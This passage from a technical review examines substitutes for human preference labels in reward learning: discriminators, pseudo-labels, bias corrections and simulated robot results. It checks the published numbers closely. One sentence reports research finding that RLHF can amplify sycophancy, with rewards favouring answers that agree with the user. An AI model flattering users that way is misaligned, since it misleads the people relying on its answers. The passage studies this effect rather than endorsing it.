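They also show that if hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every alternative independently, the learned order matches the order of average worth. But no method, including training a discriminator, can always recover that order from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

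### What a stand-in can add

The discriminator's labels contain no new information about the person, because anyone with the original answers, the unlabelled clips and the training program could compute every label without asking the person anything else. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, describes AI feedback as substituting a proxy for the probability that a person prefers one option. In the 2020 method, the discriminator learns this proxy from the person's original answers. A model pretrained on other data could add outside information, but this discriminator starts with none.

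The discriminator's labels can still help the reward model by covering more segments, since a few hundred human answers leave most of the robot's possible states unlabelled. But the reward model could also extrapolate to those states on its own, so the labels help only where the discriminator extrapolates better than the reward model does.

The discriminator may also average out random mistakes in the human answers. Zhan and colleagues suggest that it could correct labels that a person got wrong because they were tired. If a rater picks steady hops over lunges eight times out of ten and the other two answers are slips, a discriminator that learns the general pattern can label every such pair correctly. But a reward model fitted to the same answers also averages out slips, and neither network can correct a habit, such as always picking the left clip when tired, if the better clip tends to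 be on the right.

A third possible benefit is a useful inductive bias, a built-in tendency to prefer some explanations of the data over others. *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (Yao, He and Gastpar, 2025) studied preferences that depend on only a few of many features. Methods that exploit this structure needed far fewer labels and predicted preferences more accurately. If a person cares about a hopper's speed and body angle, a discriminator restricted to those two features might learn from very few answers. The 2020 discriminator has no such restriction.

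The last benefit is that a trained discriminator can label as many pairs as the reward model needs to reproduce the discriminator's judgements closely. The extra labels remove the random variation that comes from training on a small sample, but they also make the reward model copy the discriminator's mistakes more faithfully.

*When Can Proxies Improve the Sample Complexity of Preference Learning?* (Zhu, De Souza and colleagues, 2025) gives conditions under which proxy data provably reduces the number of expert labels needed. If a policy that follows the proxy treats two situations alike, a policy that follows the expert must do so too. Everything the expert policy does must also be within the proxy policy's range, and a few numbers must be enough to describe the proxy policy's behaviour. The learner can then use the proxy data to learn which situations belong together, and the expert labels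 to correct what it does in each group. A discriminator that gives careful steps and foot-dragging the same output would fail the first condition if the person cares about the difference.

### Does a binary output need fewer answers?

Zhan and colleagues expect the discriminator's binary output to reduce the number of human answers needed. But a reward model combined with the Bradley–Terry formula is also a binary classifier, since it predicts which of two segments the person will choose. Direct preference optimisation trains a generator on preferences without a separate reward model, and *DeDPO* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) rewrites its loss as binary classification in the same way. In both cases each answer supplies at most one bit of information.

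In theory, the number of labels needed depends on the complexity of the function that the network has to learn. *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) analyses an algorithm that needs a number of human labels proportional to 1/ε², where ε is the acceptable shortfall from the best policy. The number also depends on the complexity of the reward function, but not on the complexity of the robot's dynamics. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives a lower limit on the number of labels for any method that learns from binary comparisons of randomly chosen pairs. The limit includes a term proportional to d/ε², where ε is the acceptable error and d is the capacity of the class of functions, measured by the largest number of examples that the class can classify in every possible way. Halving the error quadruples this term, and doubling the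 capacity doubles it.

By this standard, the binary output does not by itself reduce the number of answers a discriminator needs. The discriminator would need fewer than the reward model if it had fewer inputs, a simpler structure or a better starting point. The one argument in its favour is that it only has to judge a clip as a whole, which could be easier to learn than dividing the credit among individual steps, as the reward model must. But the reward model still has to divide the credit later, using the discriminator's labels. The discriminator also trains without the record of which segments were compared with each other, so it may learn less from each answer.

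Zhan and colleagues do not report a direct test, which would train both networks on the same human answers and compare their accuracy on human-labelled pairs held out of training.

### Random and systematic errors

Suppose the discriminator reverses one label in five at random. A segment that should win 73 per cent of its comparisons then wins about 64 per cent (0.8 × 0.73 + 0.2 × 0.27). The preference weakens but keeps its direction, as it would at any random error rate below one half. Its distance from 50 per cent falls by two-fifths, so the reward model needs roughly 2.8 times as many labels to detect the preference as reliably. If labels are cheap, collecting more of them can make up for this kind of error.

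When the discriminator's errors are systematic, however, more labels only make the reward model more confident in the wrong answer. Suppose a person prefers steady hops to lunges in 80 of 100 comparisons, and a discriminator then labels 900 similar pairs, choosing the lunge every time. The steady hop wins only 8 per cent of the combined comparisons. With 9,900 labels from the discriminator instead of 900, it wins 0.8 per cent.

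*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) isolates this effect for language models by assuming unlimited data and a reward model that can fit anything. Under those assumptions, if raters systematically favour answers that agree with the user, the learned reward is also higher for those answers.

Pham and colleagues found a similar pattern in practice when they trained an image generator on about 1,200 human-labelled pairs and a growing number labelled by a vision-language model. With ordinary training, the generator's score on an automatic measure of human preference peaked at 21.82 with 8,000 machine-labelled pairs and fell slightly, to 21.69, with 98,000, about twelve times as many.

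### An error bound for pseudo-labels

In *LEASE*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) derived an upper bound on how much wrong pseudo-labels can harm a reward model. Their method learns from a fixed set of recorded behaviour. It trains a model of how the robot's state changes, uses it to generate new pairs of segments, and labels them with the current reward model, keeping only the labels that pass a confidence filter. Although the reward model labels its own training data here, Liu and colleagues say that the bound applies to any method that trains a reward model on pseudo-labels, which would include the 2020 method.

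The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

expected loss ≤ training loss + η · Ω + 4 · complexity + 3 · √(ln(2/δ) / (2(N_l + N_u))).

N_l is the number of human-labelled pairs and N_u is the number of pseudo-labelled pairs. The complexity term measures how well the class of reward models can fit random noise. Up to a fraction η of the pseudo-labels may be wrong, and Ω is the largest possible loss on one pair. Each wrong label changes the loss on its pair by at most Ω, so together they change the average loss by at most η · Ω.

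For example, let δ be 0.05 and Ω be 3, which is about the loss when the model gave the labelled outcome a 5 per cent chance. With 100 human labels alone, the last term is 0.41. Adding 9,900 pseudo-labels reduces it to 0.04, but if one in ten is wrong, η · Ω adds 0.30, for a total of 0.34. If one in five is wrong, the total is 0.64, which is worse than the 0.41 from human labels alone. Leaving aside the training loss and the complexity term, the pseudo-labels improve the bound only if fewer than about 12 per cent of them are wrong. These figures are loose upper limits, since a model that always gives each outcome a 50 per cent chance has a loss of only 0.69.

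Liu and colleagues assume the error rate η rather than deriving it, and they assume that some reward function in the model's class comes close to the true one. Measuring η requires human answers that the discriminator was not trained on. η measures only how often labels are wrong, so the bound is the same whether the errors are random or all favour lunging. A policy trained on the resulting reward could behave very differently in the two cases.

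The paper's second theorem limits how much worse the trained policy can be than the policy that produced the recorded data. The part of this limit due to the reward model shrinks with the square root of the number of preferences and is multiplied by (1 + C) / (1 − γ). γ is the discount factor, and C is the reward model's average error on the trained policy's behaviour divided by its average error on the recorded behaviour. With γ at 0.99, the factor is 200 if the two errors are equal and 600 if the error on the trained policy's behaviour is five times as large. Keeping the policy close to the recorded behaviour can keep C small.

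This second theorem assumes the preferences are genuine and does not include the error rate η. Liu and colleagues argue that pseudo-labels let the method reach the same accuracy with fewer human answers, but the theorem does not establish how many fewer.

### Correcting the stand-in with human answers

Two papers from 2026 use a small number of human labels to estimate a stand-in's bias and subtract it. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) does this for language models. A person and the stand-in both label the same small set of pairs. For each pair, the method calculates the training loss with both the stand-in's label and the person's. The average difference between the two losses estimates the bias, which the method subtracts from the loss on the stand-in's large dataset.

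Pham and colleagues use a similar correction and show that it amounts to changing the labels. A pair that only the stand-in has labelled keeps its label. A pair that the person has also labelled gets the stand-in's label plus a multiple of the person's label minus the stand-in's. The multiple is the total number of pairs divided by the number with human labels.

In the lunging example, 100 of the 1,000 pairs have human labels, so the multiple is 10. The discriminator's label for the steady hop is always 0. In the 80 pairs where the person chose the steady hop, the corrected label is 0 + 10 × (1 − 0), or 10. In all the others it is 0. The average over the 1,000 pairs is 0.8, which matches the person's preference. Simply combining the labels gave 0.08. The correction works no matter how bad the discriminator is, but it counts each human label ten times, including any mistaken ones.

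A good stand-in still reduces the number of human labels needed. In the error bound of Xia and colleagues, the term for human data is proportional to √(ν/n), where n is the number of human labels and ν is the rate at which the stand-in disagrees with the person. If they disagree on one pair in five, this term is the same size as with five times as many human labels and no stand-in. A second term shrinks as the number of machine labels grows. A third term appears when the human-labelled pairs come from a different source than the rest and the method has to estimate how the two sources differ.

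The theory requires the human-labelled pairs to cover the kinds of behaviour that the discriminator is used to label. This condition fails when the robot learns new behaviour. If the person compared only early stumbling, reweighting their answers cannot reveal the discriminator's bias in labelling running.

Xia and colleagues tested their correction on generating positive film reviews, with 20 per cent of the true labels available. The model trained with the correction beat the starting model in 93.3 per cent of comparisons, against 83.9 per cent for ordinary training on the mixed labels and 96.1 per cent for training on all the true labels. However, they made the stand-in's labels by reversing 40 per cent of the true ones at random, so the test did not include the systematic bias that the theory addresses. The "human" labels also came from a language model.

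Pham and colleagues used real machine judges in their image experiments. With 1,250 human labels alone, their smaller generator scored 21.76. Adding 3,750 labels from CLIP, an image-and-text model that agreed with people only about half the time, lowered the score to 21.46. The correction raised it to 21.90, about the same as with 5,000 human labels. When the generator labelled its own training pairs, the correction raised the score only from 21.79 to 21.84.

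Pham and colleagues had expected self-labelling to benefit less. Their theory requires the judge to learn from different data than the model it teaches. A judge trained on the human-labelled pairs may reproduce those answers, so the difference between its labels and the person's falls to zero, leaving nothing to correct. The 2020 discriminator has the same problem because it trains on the human answers. Using the correction would mean keeping some human answers out of its training and collecting new ones as the robot's behaviour changes.

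## The 2020 simulation experiments

Zhan and colleagues tested their discriminator only in simulation, on four robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator common in robot-learning research. The swimmer pushes itself through a fluid, the hopper has one leg, the cheetah runs on two and the ant has four. Each robot's task is to move forward. The team used the simulator's true reward to score the robots, which learned without it in all but one condition.

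The preprint dates from October 2020, and Zhan and colleagues published a journal version in IEEE Robotics and Automation Letters in 2021. The preprint does not link to code, and there seems to be no published replication.

### The six conditions

In one condition the robot learned from the true reward. In the other five it learned from preference labels given by a scripted teacher, people or the discriminator. An episode here means 400,000 steps of simulated practice. The hopper trained for at least 182 episodes, so the table includes the total that each schedule implies after 200 episodes.

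| Source of labels | First batch | Later labels | Total after 200 episodes | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward, no labels | – | – | – | 6 |
| Scripted teacher, 175 | 175 | 175 per 100 episodes | 525 | 6 |
| People, 175 | 175 | 6 per episode | 1,375 | 3 |
| People, 345 | 345 | 6 per episode | 1,545 | 3 |
| Discriminator, 50 | 50 | 50 per 100 episodes | 150 | 6 |
| Discriminator, 175 | 175 | 175 per 100 episodes | 525 | 6 |

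The figures of 50 and 175 for the discriminator are the numbers of labels it produced. Zhan and colleagues do not say how many human answers it learned from beforehand, how many people gave them, or who those people were.

### The scores

The final rewards, averaged over the runs, were as follows. Zhan and colleagues took the scores in the last row from the 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues.

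| Source of labels | Swimmer | Hopper | Cheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward, no labels | 88 | 3,322 | 1,882 | 8 |
| Scripted teacher, 175 | 140 | 4,063 | 5,514 | 617 |
| People, 175 | 107 | 1,462 | 1,158 | −128 |
| People, 345 | 140 | 2,758 | 2,712 | 292 |
| Discriminator, 50 | 167 | 3,961 | 3,485 | 808 |
| Discriminator, 175 | 131 | 4,124 | 8,238 | 878 |
| 2017 method | 100 | 3,900 | 5,600 | −100 |

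With batches of 50 labels, the robots that learned from the discriminator beat both human conditions on all four tasks. With batches of 175, they beat both on every task except the swimmer, where they scored 131 and the larger human condition scored 140. The biggest gap was on the cheetah, where the robot that learned from the discriminator scored 8,238, three times the better human score and more than four times the score from the true reward.

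Some of the differences are too small to interpret. On the hopper, the discriminator beat the scripted teacher by 1.5 per cent. The team's learning curves show the variance between runs, but its final scores do not, and each human average comes from three runs.

### How many labels each source gave

The conditions differed in both the source and the number of labels, so any difference in scores could be due to label quality, quantity, or both. It is unclear which source provided more labels.

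According to the printed schedule, people would have given 1,545 labels over 200 episodes in the larger human condition, about ten times the 150 that the discriminator gave in its smaller condition. If so, robots trained on those 150 labels did better on all four tasks than robots trained on the 1,545 labels from people, even though the discriminator had learned only from people. This would be remarkable and hard to explain by the labels alone.

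But other figures in the preprint do not fit the schedule. Zhan and colleagues write that a typical experiment with people took less than an hour of their time. At 5 seconds per answer, an hour allows 720 answers, and the larger human condition would have passed that number after about 62 episodes. Zhan and colleagues also estimate that the discriminator saved 17.5 hours of human labelling on the hopper, which at the same rate is 12,600 answers, or 24 times the schedule's total for the discriminator. This equals 175 labels in each of 72 episodes. If the discriminator labelled 175 pairs per episode rather than per 100 episodes, it supplied far more labels than the people did, and the extra labels alone could explain its lead.

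The two human conditions differ only in the first batch, which had 170 more labels in one of them. According to the printed schedule, the extra labels increase the total after 200 episodes by 12 per cent, yet the cheetah's score more than doubled and the hopper's nearly doubled. Zhan and colleagues suspect that the smaller batch contained too few correct answers to make up for people's mistakes. Early labels may matter a great deal, but with so few runs, an increase this large could also be due to chance.

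### Beating the scripted teacher

The scripted teacher and the larger discriminator condition had the same schedule, but the robots trained on the discriminator's labels scored 49 per cent higher on the cheetah and 42 per cent higher on the ant. If the scripted teacher ranked segments exactly by the reward that the team used for scoring, no labels could be more accurate than the teacher's, so label accuracy cannot explain the higher scores.

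One possible reason is that some of the teacher's labels may have been wrong, since by one of the preprint's two accounts they came from the trained learning algorithm. The training also differed, because people and the scripted teacher supplied plain choices, while the printed loss for the discriminator's labels uses its two outputs. These softer labels might have given the policy a smoother reward to follow.

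The discriminator might also have learned something useful from the people who trained it, such as the preference for an upright ant that helped in 2017. But in the 2020 results, the hopper, cheetah and ant all scored lower when trained on the people's own labels than when trained on the scripted teacher's. If the advantage came from human judgement, it should have appeared there too, unless mistakes or a shortage of labels hid it.

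Telling these explanations apart would require changing only the source of the labels while keeping the segments, the number of labels and the loss the same. The 2020 experiments did not make this comparison. They also did not train a reward model only on the human answers used to train the discriminator, which would have shown what the discriminator added.

### A weak baseline and borrowed scores

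In the 2020 table, training with the scripted teacher scores nearly three times as high as training on the true reward on the cheetah, and on the ant it scores 617 compared with 8. Gaps this large are unexpected because the final score measures the true reward, and in 2017 the scripted teacher beat true-reward training only slightly.

Differences this large suggest that the true-reward robots trained badly. In the same year, Cao and colleagues used a different algorithm to train a simulated cheetah on its true reward and reached a score between 3,000 and 3,500, although their version of the task may have differed. Zhan and colleagues' true-reward baseline also cannot have used the same policy objective as the other conditions, since that objective requires preferred and non-preferred segments. They call the baseline a typical reinforcement-learning method and do not specify it further. The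 discriminator's lead over the true reward therefore combines the effects of a different reward and a different learning algorithm.

The scores in the last row have a different problem, because Zhan and colleagues did not run the 2017 method themselves. The numbers are round, so Zhan and colleagues probably read them off the published learning curves, but they do not say which ones. Christiano and colleagues used another learning algorithm, trust region policy optimisation, and clips of 1.5 seconds instead of 5. They also changed the tasks by dropping the torque penalty and by penalising a robot for falling over instead of ending the episode early.

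They made this last change because ending an episode at a fall reveals part of the task. A robot that collects reward only while the episode lasts can learn to stay upright without any labels about falling. Zhan and colleagues don't mention making this change. If their hopper's episodes still ended at a fall, it had help that the 2017 hopper did not, and its lead of 4,124 to 3,900 is little evidence of which method is better.

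### How accurate the discriminator was

Zhan and colleagues checked the discriminator's labels with GAN-test, which originally measured how accurately a network trained on real data classifies generated data. They trained the discriminator on sampled pairs, then compared its labels for newly generated segments with the scripted teacher's choices. They plotted the result only for the hopper. They report that accuracy stayed high in both discriminator conditions and was higher and steadier with batches of 175 labels than with batches of 50. They concluded that further human answers would add little.

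This curve is the study's only direct evidence on whether the discriminator's labels become less reliable as the robot improves, as theory gives reason to expect. The result is encouraging for the hopper. But both discriminators received further training on human preferences along the way, and the team did not test one without it, so the curve cannot show whether the discriminator would have stayed reliable on its own. The study has no such curve for the cheetah, whose high score most needs explaining.

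The test measured the discriminator's agreement with a reward, although the discriminator is supposed to reproduce a person's preferences. Those preferences can differ from the reward, as they did for the upright ant in 2017, and a discriminator that had learned them accurately would then score lower on this test. A better check would compare its labels with answers from the same people on pairs left out of its training.

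### The savings in human time

Zhan and colleagues make two headline claims about human time. One is a reduction of 84 per cent compared with the 2017 method. They put the human time for their own method at 0.08 to 0.83 hours, and for the 2017 method at 0.5 to 5 hours. The arithmetic is right:

1 − 0.08/0.5 = 0.84, and 1 − 0.83/5 ≈ 0.83.

The inputs are less certain. At 5 seconds an answer, 0.08 to 0.83 hours is roughly 60 to 600 answers, but the preprint reports no count of human answers that matches this range. Both hour figures are one-sixth of the 2017 figures, after rounding, and Zhan and colleagues do not explain how they got them.

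The 2017 range also includes Atari games, which the 2020 study did not cover, and its upper end comes from them. A robot task in 2017 took 700 labels, or about 58 minutes at 5 seconds each. Needing only 60 answers would save 91 per cent of that time, and needing 600 would save 14 per cent.

Five seconds is also little time to compare two clips that each last 5 seconds. A person who watches both side by side to the end has no time left to decide, and watching one after the other takes 10 seconds. The contractors in 2017 needed 3 to 5 seconds for much shorter clips. The estimate also leaves out the time spent reading the instructions and studying the labelled examples.

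Zhan and colleagues also claim, in the abstract and the conclusion, that the method saves about 99.8 per cent of human time with no loss of performance, but they give no calculation. The figure may combine two others. According to the abstract of the 2017 paper, people had to judge less than 1 per cent of the robot's experience. Reducing 1 per cent by 84 per cent leaves 0.16 per cent, a saving of 99.84 per cent. If so, the saving is relative to a person judging everything the robot does, which nobody had proposed as a practical method.

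Two smaller percentages in the preprint seem to be based on the number of further training sessions per episode, rather than on the number of answers. For the hopper, Zhan and colleagues write that the discriminator with batches of 50 used 1.1 per cent of the human queries, which matches two sessions of further training in 182 episodes. They give less than 1 per cent for the discriminator with batches of 175, which fits its one session in a run of more than 100 episodes. Calculated this way, neither figure depends on how many questions a person answered in a session, so neither measures human effort.

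### Cao, Wong and Lin's estimator

Cao and colleagues claimed that the regression model they used as a stand-in saved much less, up to 30 per cent of the human input. They published the work in IEEE Transactions on Neural Networks and Learning Systems in 2021. Their code, based on an implementation of the 2017 system, is on GitHub in kaichiuwong's *RLHPS* repository.

The estimator learns from graded labels between 0 and 1. In the experiments a scripted teacher calculated these from the true reward, so the "human inputs" that the estimator replaced were themselves simulated. The program sorts the rewards of all the recorded segments and finds the values r_min and r_max that cut off the lowest and the highest tenth. It then computes

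g = (winner's reward − r_min) / (r_max − r_min), limited to the range 0 to 1,

and sets the label to 0.5 + 0.5 · g if the left segment wins, or 0.5 − 0.5 · g if the right one does.

This formula contains the winner's reward but not the loser's. Suppose r_min is 0 and r_max is 10. If the left segment earns 9 and the right one 8.9, the label is 0.95, which is nearly certain, though the segments are almost equal. If the left earns 2 and the right earns −5, the label is only 0.6. The label therefore measures how good the winner is, not how far ahead it is. An ordinary comparison gives no information about the winner's absolute reward, and people grading clips might not grade them this way.

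Cao and colleagues compared graded labels with plain ones and with training on the true reward using proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. They used the same four kinds of robot as Zhan and colleagues and added a two-legged walker. With 1,400 labels, the walker scored about 1,000 points higher with graded labels than with plain ones, and about 1,500 higher than with the true reward. The swimmer scored about 350 with graded labels, 300 with plain labels and 150 with the true reward. The cheetah scored about 4,000 with graded labels, compared with 3,000 to 3,500 for both alternatives. On the hopper, all the methods finished with similar scores. Some advantage over plain labels is to be expected, because the grades contain extra information about the true reward.

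A high score did not always look good on video. Cao and colleagues noticed that the walker moved very slowly towards its goal.

### Replacing 30 or 50 per cent of the labels

The team tested the estimator with the total kept at 1,400 labels. In one version, the scripted teacher supplied 980 labels and the estimator predicted the other 420. In the second, each supplied 700. For each robot, the team tried linear regression and support vector regression, and used whichever predicted the labels with the lower mean squared error.

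| Robot | Error, linear regression | Error, support vector regression | Score with 30 per cent predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 0.0514 | 0.0099 | Highest of all methods |
| Hopper | 0.0688 | 0.0122 | Highest of all methods |
| Swimmer | 0.0239 | 0.0737 | Similar to no prediction |
| Ant | 0.0356 | 0.0637 | Similar to no prediction |
| Cheetah | 0.0607 | 0.0725 | Worse than no prediction |

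The scores vary with the errors of the better estimator. Replacing 30 per cent of the labels did no harm where the estimator was most accurate, but it did harm on the cheetah, where the estimator was least accurate. Five robots is a small sample, but we would expect this pattern if the estimator's accuracy determines whether it helps.

If the segments' rewards were spread evenly between r_min and r_max, a model that called every pair a tie would have a mean squared error of 0.125. The walker's best error is less than a tenth of that, and the cheetah's, 0.0607, is about half. The square root of 0.0607 is about 0.25, so a typical error on the cheetah is half the distance between a tie and a certain win. A prediction can also pick the wrong winner with a small squared error. For example, predicting 0.45 when the true label is 0.55 has a squared error of only 0.01. Cao and colleagues do not report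 how often this happened.

The time saved was modest. Cao and colleagues assume 1 second per label, so 420 labels take 7 minutes. At the speed of the 2017 contractors, the same labels would take 21 to 35 minutes. Cao and colleagues also give a figure of 25 minutes for Atari games, but they report no Atari experiments.

The researchers measured the 30 per cent saving against their own system with 1,400 graded labels, not against a system with 980 graded labels and no estimator. If 980 labels would have done as well without the estimator, its predictions contributed nothing.

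The team also trained robots on 700 graded labels without an estimator, which allows a rough check on the version with 700 predicted labels. Those robots scored higher than robots trained on the true reward on every task except the hopper. With 700 predictions added, performance fell to about the level of the true reward, so on these results the robots would have done better without the predictions. Cao and colleagues blame the larger prediction errors of an estimator trained on fewer labels, and they advise replacing no more than 30 per cent of the labels. The timing of the labels could also have contributed, since the estimator learned from preferences that the system collected at the start of training.

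## Simulation experiments with other substitutes for human labels

A robot can also learn from fewer human labels without a separate network that imitates the person. The reward model can label new pairs for itself, a discriminator can serve directly as the reward, or a program can rank behaviour by how the robot produced it. Most robot experiments on these designs date from 2019 to 2023. Newer methods often take labels from pretrained vision-language models, which a later section covers.

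### The reward model labels its own pairs

*SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) trained a reward model partly on its own predictions, keeping only those made with near certainty. It added this to PEBBLE, a 2021 system for learning from preferences. PEBBLE first lets the robot explore without reward, so that the first clips the teacher compares are varied. It then trains the policy with soft actor-critic, and recalculates the rewards stored with past experience whenever the reward model changes.

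SURF changes only how the reward model trains. Each training step works as follows:

1. The program draws a batch of pairs that the teacher has labelled, and four times as many unlabelled pairs from the robot's past behaviour.
2. The reward model predicts the winner of each unlabelled pair, and this prediction becomes the pseudo-label.
3. The program discards the pair unless the predicted probability is above a threshold, which is 0.99 on most tasks and 0.999 on three of them.
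4. The program crops the segments in all the remaining pairs at random, and the reward model trains on the cropped versions.

The stored segments are 60 steps long and the crops are 45 to 55. Both crops in a pair have the same length, because the model compares total rewards, but they can start at different points. The idea is that a teacher who prefers one clip would probably still prefer it if it began or ended a moment earlier. One answer then provides many slightly different training examples.

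A threshold of 0.99 requires only a small difference in average reward between two segments. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a probability of 0.99 corresponds to a difference of ln 99, or about 4.6, between their total rewards. Two 60-step segments therefore pass the filter if their average rewards per step differ by at least about 0.08, on the reward model's scale of −1 to 1. For a threshold of 0.999, the required difference is about 0.12.

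The teacher labels the pairs on which three copies of the reward model disagree most. The filter keeps the model's own labels only for pairs on which it is confident, so close decisions never get a pseudo-label. If the model's probabilities were accurate, at most one kept label in 100 would be wrong. But a model trained on a few hundred answers can be confident and wrong. For example, if it has wrongly learned to reward lunging, a pair with a lot of lunging in one segment and none in the other will pass the filter with the wrong label.

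Training on a kept pseudo-label also changes the reward model little if the pair is unaltered. The correction, label minus prediction, is less than 0.01, compared with 0.5 for a teacher's label on a pair to which the model gives even odds. Cropping the segments can make the pseudo-label more useful. If the model gives the full segments a probability of 0.995 but the cropped ones only 0.90, the correction is 0.10, and training makes its predictions for the two versions more consistent.

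### What SURF saved, and which part saved it

Park and colleagues tested SURF with a scripted teacher on six tasks for a simulated robot arm and three for walking or running robots. They ran each task five times and gave SURF and PEBBLE the same number of labels, from 400 to 10,000 for the arm and either 100 or 1,000 for the other robots.

On one arm task, with a few hundred labels, SURF succeeded nearly 100 per cent of the time and PEBBLE about 50 per cent. SURF also matched soft actor-critic trained on the true reward on four of the six arm tasks. One of these was opening a window, for which SURF needed 400 labels and PEBBLE, in an earlier paper, had needed 2,500. Contractors in 2017 took three to five seconds per answer, and at that rate 2,100 fewer labels would save a person roughly two to three hours.

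SURF differs from PEBBLE in both pseudo-labelling and cropping, so its lead does not show the effect of pseudo-labelling alone. Park and colleagues tested them separately and together on the walker, a two-legged robot, with 100 labels. Pseudo-labelling alone made learning faster and raised the final score. Cropping alone also helped, and the combination did best. They found the same pattern on the window task with 400 labels and on a hammering task with 10,000.

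Pseudo-labelling helped even without cropping, which is a little surprising because its corrections are so small. There may be enough of them to compensate. SURF draws 100 unlabelled pairs for every labelled one when the budget is below 1,000 labels, and ten when the budget is larger. The advantage over PEBBLE on the walker was greatest with 50 or 100 labels and smaller with 200 or 400.

Park and colleagues also varied the threshold on the walker. Values of 0.97, 0.99 and 0.999 gave similar results, but the lowest value, 0.95, which is common in image classification, did worse. They suggest that preference labels need a higher threshold because there are only two classes. They did not test SURF without a filter, so these results don't show how much harm unfiltered labels would do.

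Raising the number of unlabelled pairs from four to seven per labelled pair lowered performance slightly, perhaps because the reward model overfitted to its own pseudo-labels. The weight of the pseudo-labels in the loss mattered more than the number of unlabelled pairs or the threshold. Someone using SURF on a new task would have to choose all three settings without a true reward to check them against. Park and colleagues do not explain why three of their tasks used the stricter threshold.

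Other ways of altering the data were less useful than cropping. Multiplying the robot's sensor readings by a random factor between 0.8 and 1.2 helped somewhat, but adding random noise to them made the results worse. Combining either one with cropping worked no better than cropping alone. When learning from camera images, SURF with 200 labels did about as well on the walker as training on the true reward.

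### Checking confidence against each person's choices

SURF uses the reward model's confidence without checking it. Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PerSPL*, instead compare the model's scores with what each person chose. They tested this on written responses from language models and people, not on robots, so it could replace SURF's filter but is unproven for robot control.

PerSPL starts with a few comparisons from each user and a large pool of responses that nobody has compared. It labels these responses one at a time, but the Bradley–Terry model fixes only the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Xu and colleagues give the example of a model that scores the preferred and rejected responses to one prompt at 101 and 100, and those to another prompt at 1 and 0. The model gets both comparisons right, but the rejected response to the first prompt scores higher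 than the preferred response to the second, so no single cutoff can separate good responses from bad ones. SURF avoids this problem by labelling pairs.

The 2020 discriminator has a similar problem when it puts segments from separate comparisons on one scale. PerSPL handles this by adding the square of each pair's average score to the training loss as a penalty, which pulls the scores in both example pairs towards 0.5 and −0.5.

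The next step fits a curve for each user that converts scores into probabilities and never falls as the score rises. Suppose a user's rejected responses have scores of −0.8, −0.3 and 0.1, and their preferred ones −0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. The fitted probability is 0 for the two lowest scores and 1 for the two highest. The preferred response at −0.1 scored below the rejected one at 0.1, so both get 0.5. A new response with a score of 0.7 then counts as preferred, and one with a score of 0 gets no label. The same response can get different labels for different users.

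The reward model then trains on both the human comparisons and the confident pseudo-labels. The system resets the reward model to random weights at the start of each round, which may stop it from carrying early mistakes forward, but the new pseudo-labels still come from the previous round's model.

PerSPL's accuracy, averaged over five runs, was the highest on all four datasets, but only by 0.3 to 2.6 percentage points. The largest lead was on Chatbot Arena, which contains real people's choices between chatbot answers. With 12 comparisons from each new user, PerSPL correctly predicted 81.0 per cent of their other choices, compared with 78.4 per cent for the next best method. Two of the four datasets used simulated users.

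The comparison methods learned only from labelled data. Xu and colleagues left out earlier pseudo-label methods because those learn one set of preferences for everybody. The main comparison therefore does not separate the benefit of individual calibration from the benefit of extra data. PerSPL also fits the curve to the same comparisons that the reward model trains on, so a model that had memorised a user's 12 answers would look more reliable than it was.

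### Demonstrations and preferences in one discriminator

*Adversarial Imitation Learning with Preferences* (2023) trains one network on both demonstrations and preference labels and uses its output as the robot's reward, without a separate reward model.

The difficulty is that a discriminator compares the expert with the robot's current policy, whereas a preference label should stay true however the policy changes. Suppose the expert takes some action with probability 0.6 and the robot takes it with probability 0.3. The network estimates the logarithm of the ratio between the robot's probability and the expert's:

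φ = ln 0.3 − ln 0.6 = −0.69.

With −φ as the reward, the action earns 0.69. Once the robot also takes the action with probability 0.6, φ is 0 and the action earns nothing, although it is as good as before. To judge preferences, the method therefore adds back the logarithm of the robot's own probability:

r(s, a) = ln π(a|s) − φ(s, a).

In the example, this gives −0.51 both times, which is the natural logarithm of the expert's probability, 0.6. The paper's loss for demonstrations gives φ the opposite sign, so a program has to reverse one of the two signs to work.

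The preference part of the loss sums r over each of two segments and applies a penalty only when the preferred segment has the lower total. The usual Bradley–Terry loss keeps pushing the totals apart even when they are in the right order, and in the experiments this made training unstable when the segments were similar in quality. Leaving out the robot's own probability also led to poor results.

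But the policy trains on −φ alone, because the robot's own probability tended to dominate the reward. The robot therefore maximises a slightly different quantity from the one the preference labels helped to fit.

The experiments used six arm tasks from the same benchmark as SURF, with ten runs and a scripted teacher that supplied 20 labels every 5,000 steps. The main runs lasted 800,000 steps, so the teacher supplied 3,200 labels in each, but the program kept only about the latest 300 for training. The method performed about as well as PEBBLE when it used preferences alone. Adding one expert demonstration made it learn faster than both PEBBLE and a version of PEBBLE whose policy began by copying the demonstration. When the method used only the demonstration, learning soon stalled at a low success rate.

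Another experiment, on opening a window, varied the amount of each kind of data. The imperfect demonstrations came from partly trained policies that, on average, did not complete the task. The table gives the success rates as percentages.

| Labels per 5,000 steps | No demonstration | One expert demonstration | One imperfect demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 55 | 7 |
| 1 | 8 | 77 | 75 |
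| 5 | 65 | 85 | 83 |
| 10 | 72 | 98 | 97 |
| 20 | 98 | 97 | 100 |

In the second row, one label per 5,000 steps and an imperfect demonstration were each nearly useless alone, but together they raised the success rate to 75 per cent. The demonstration may have brought the robot close enough to the window for the comparisons to be informative. With 20 labels per 5,000 steps, the demonstration made no clear difference.

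These figures are noisy. They are all multiples of one-sixtieth, so each is probably an average over 60 test episodes. With 20 labels per 5,000 steps, success fell from 97 to 82 per cent when the number of expert demonstrations rose from one to three, which is hard to explain except by chance.

The comparison with PEBBLE is not exact either. The discriminator was a smaller network than PEBBLE's reward models, and it trained every 20 steps, while PEBBLE's reward models trained only when new labels arrived. The discriminator has to train often to keep up with the policy, which is a drawback of the design. On the simulated cheetah, PEBBLE performed better at first, but the two methods finished about level.

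### Demonstrations and ratings

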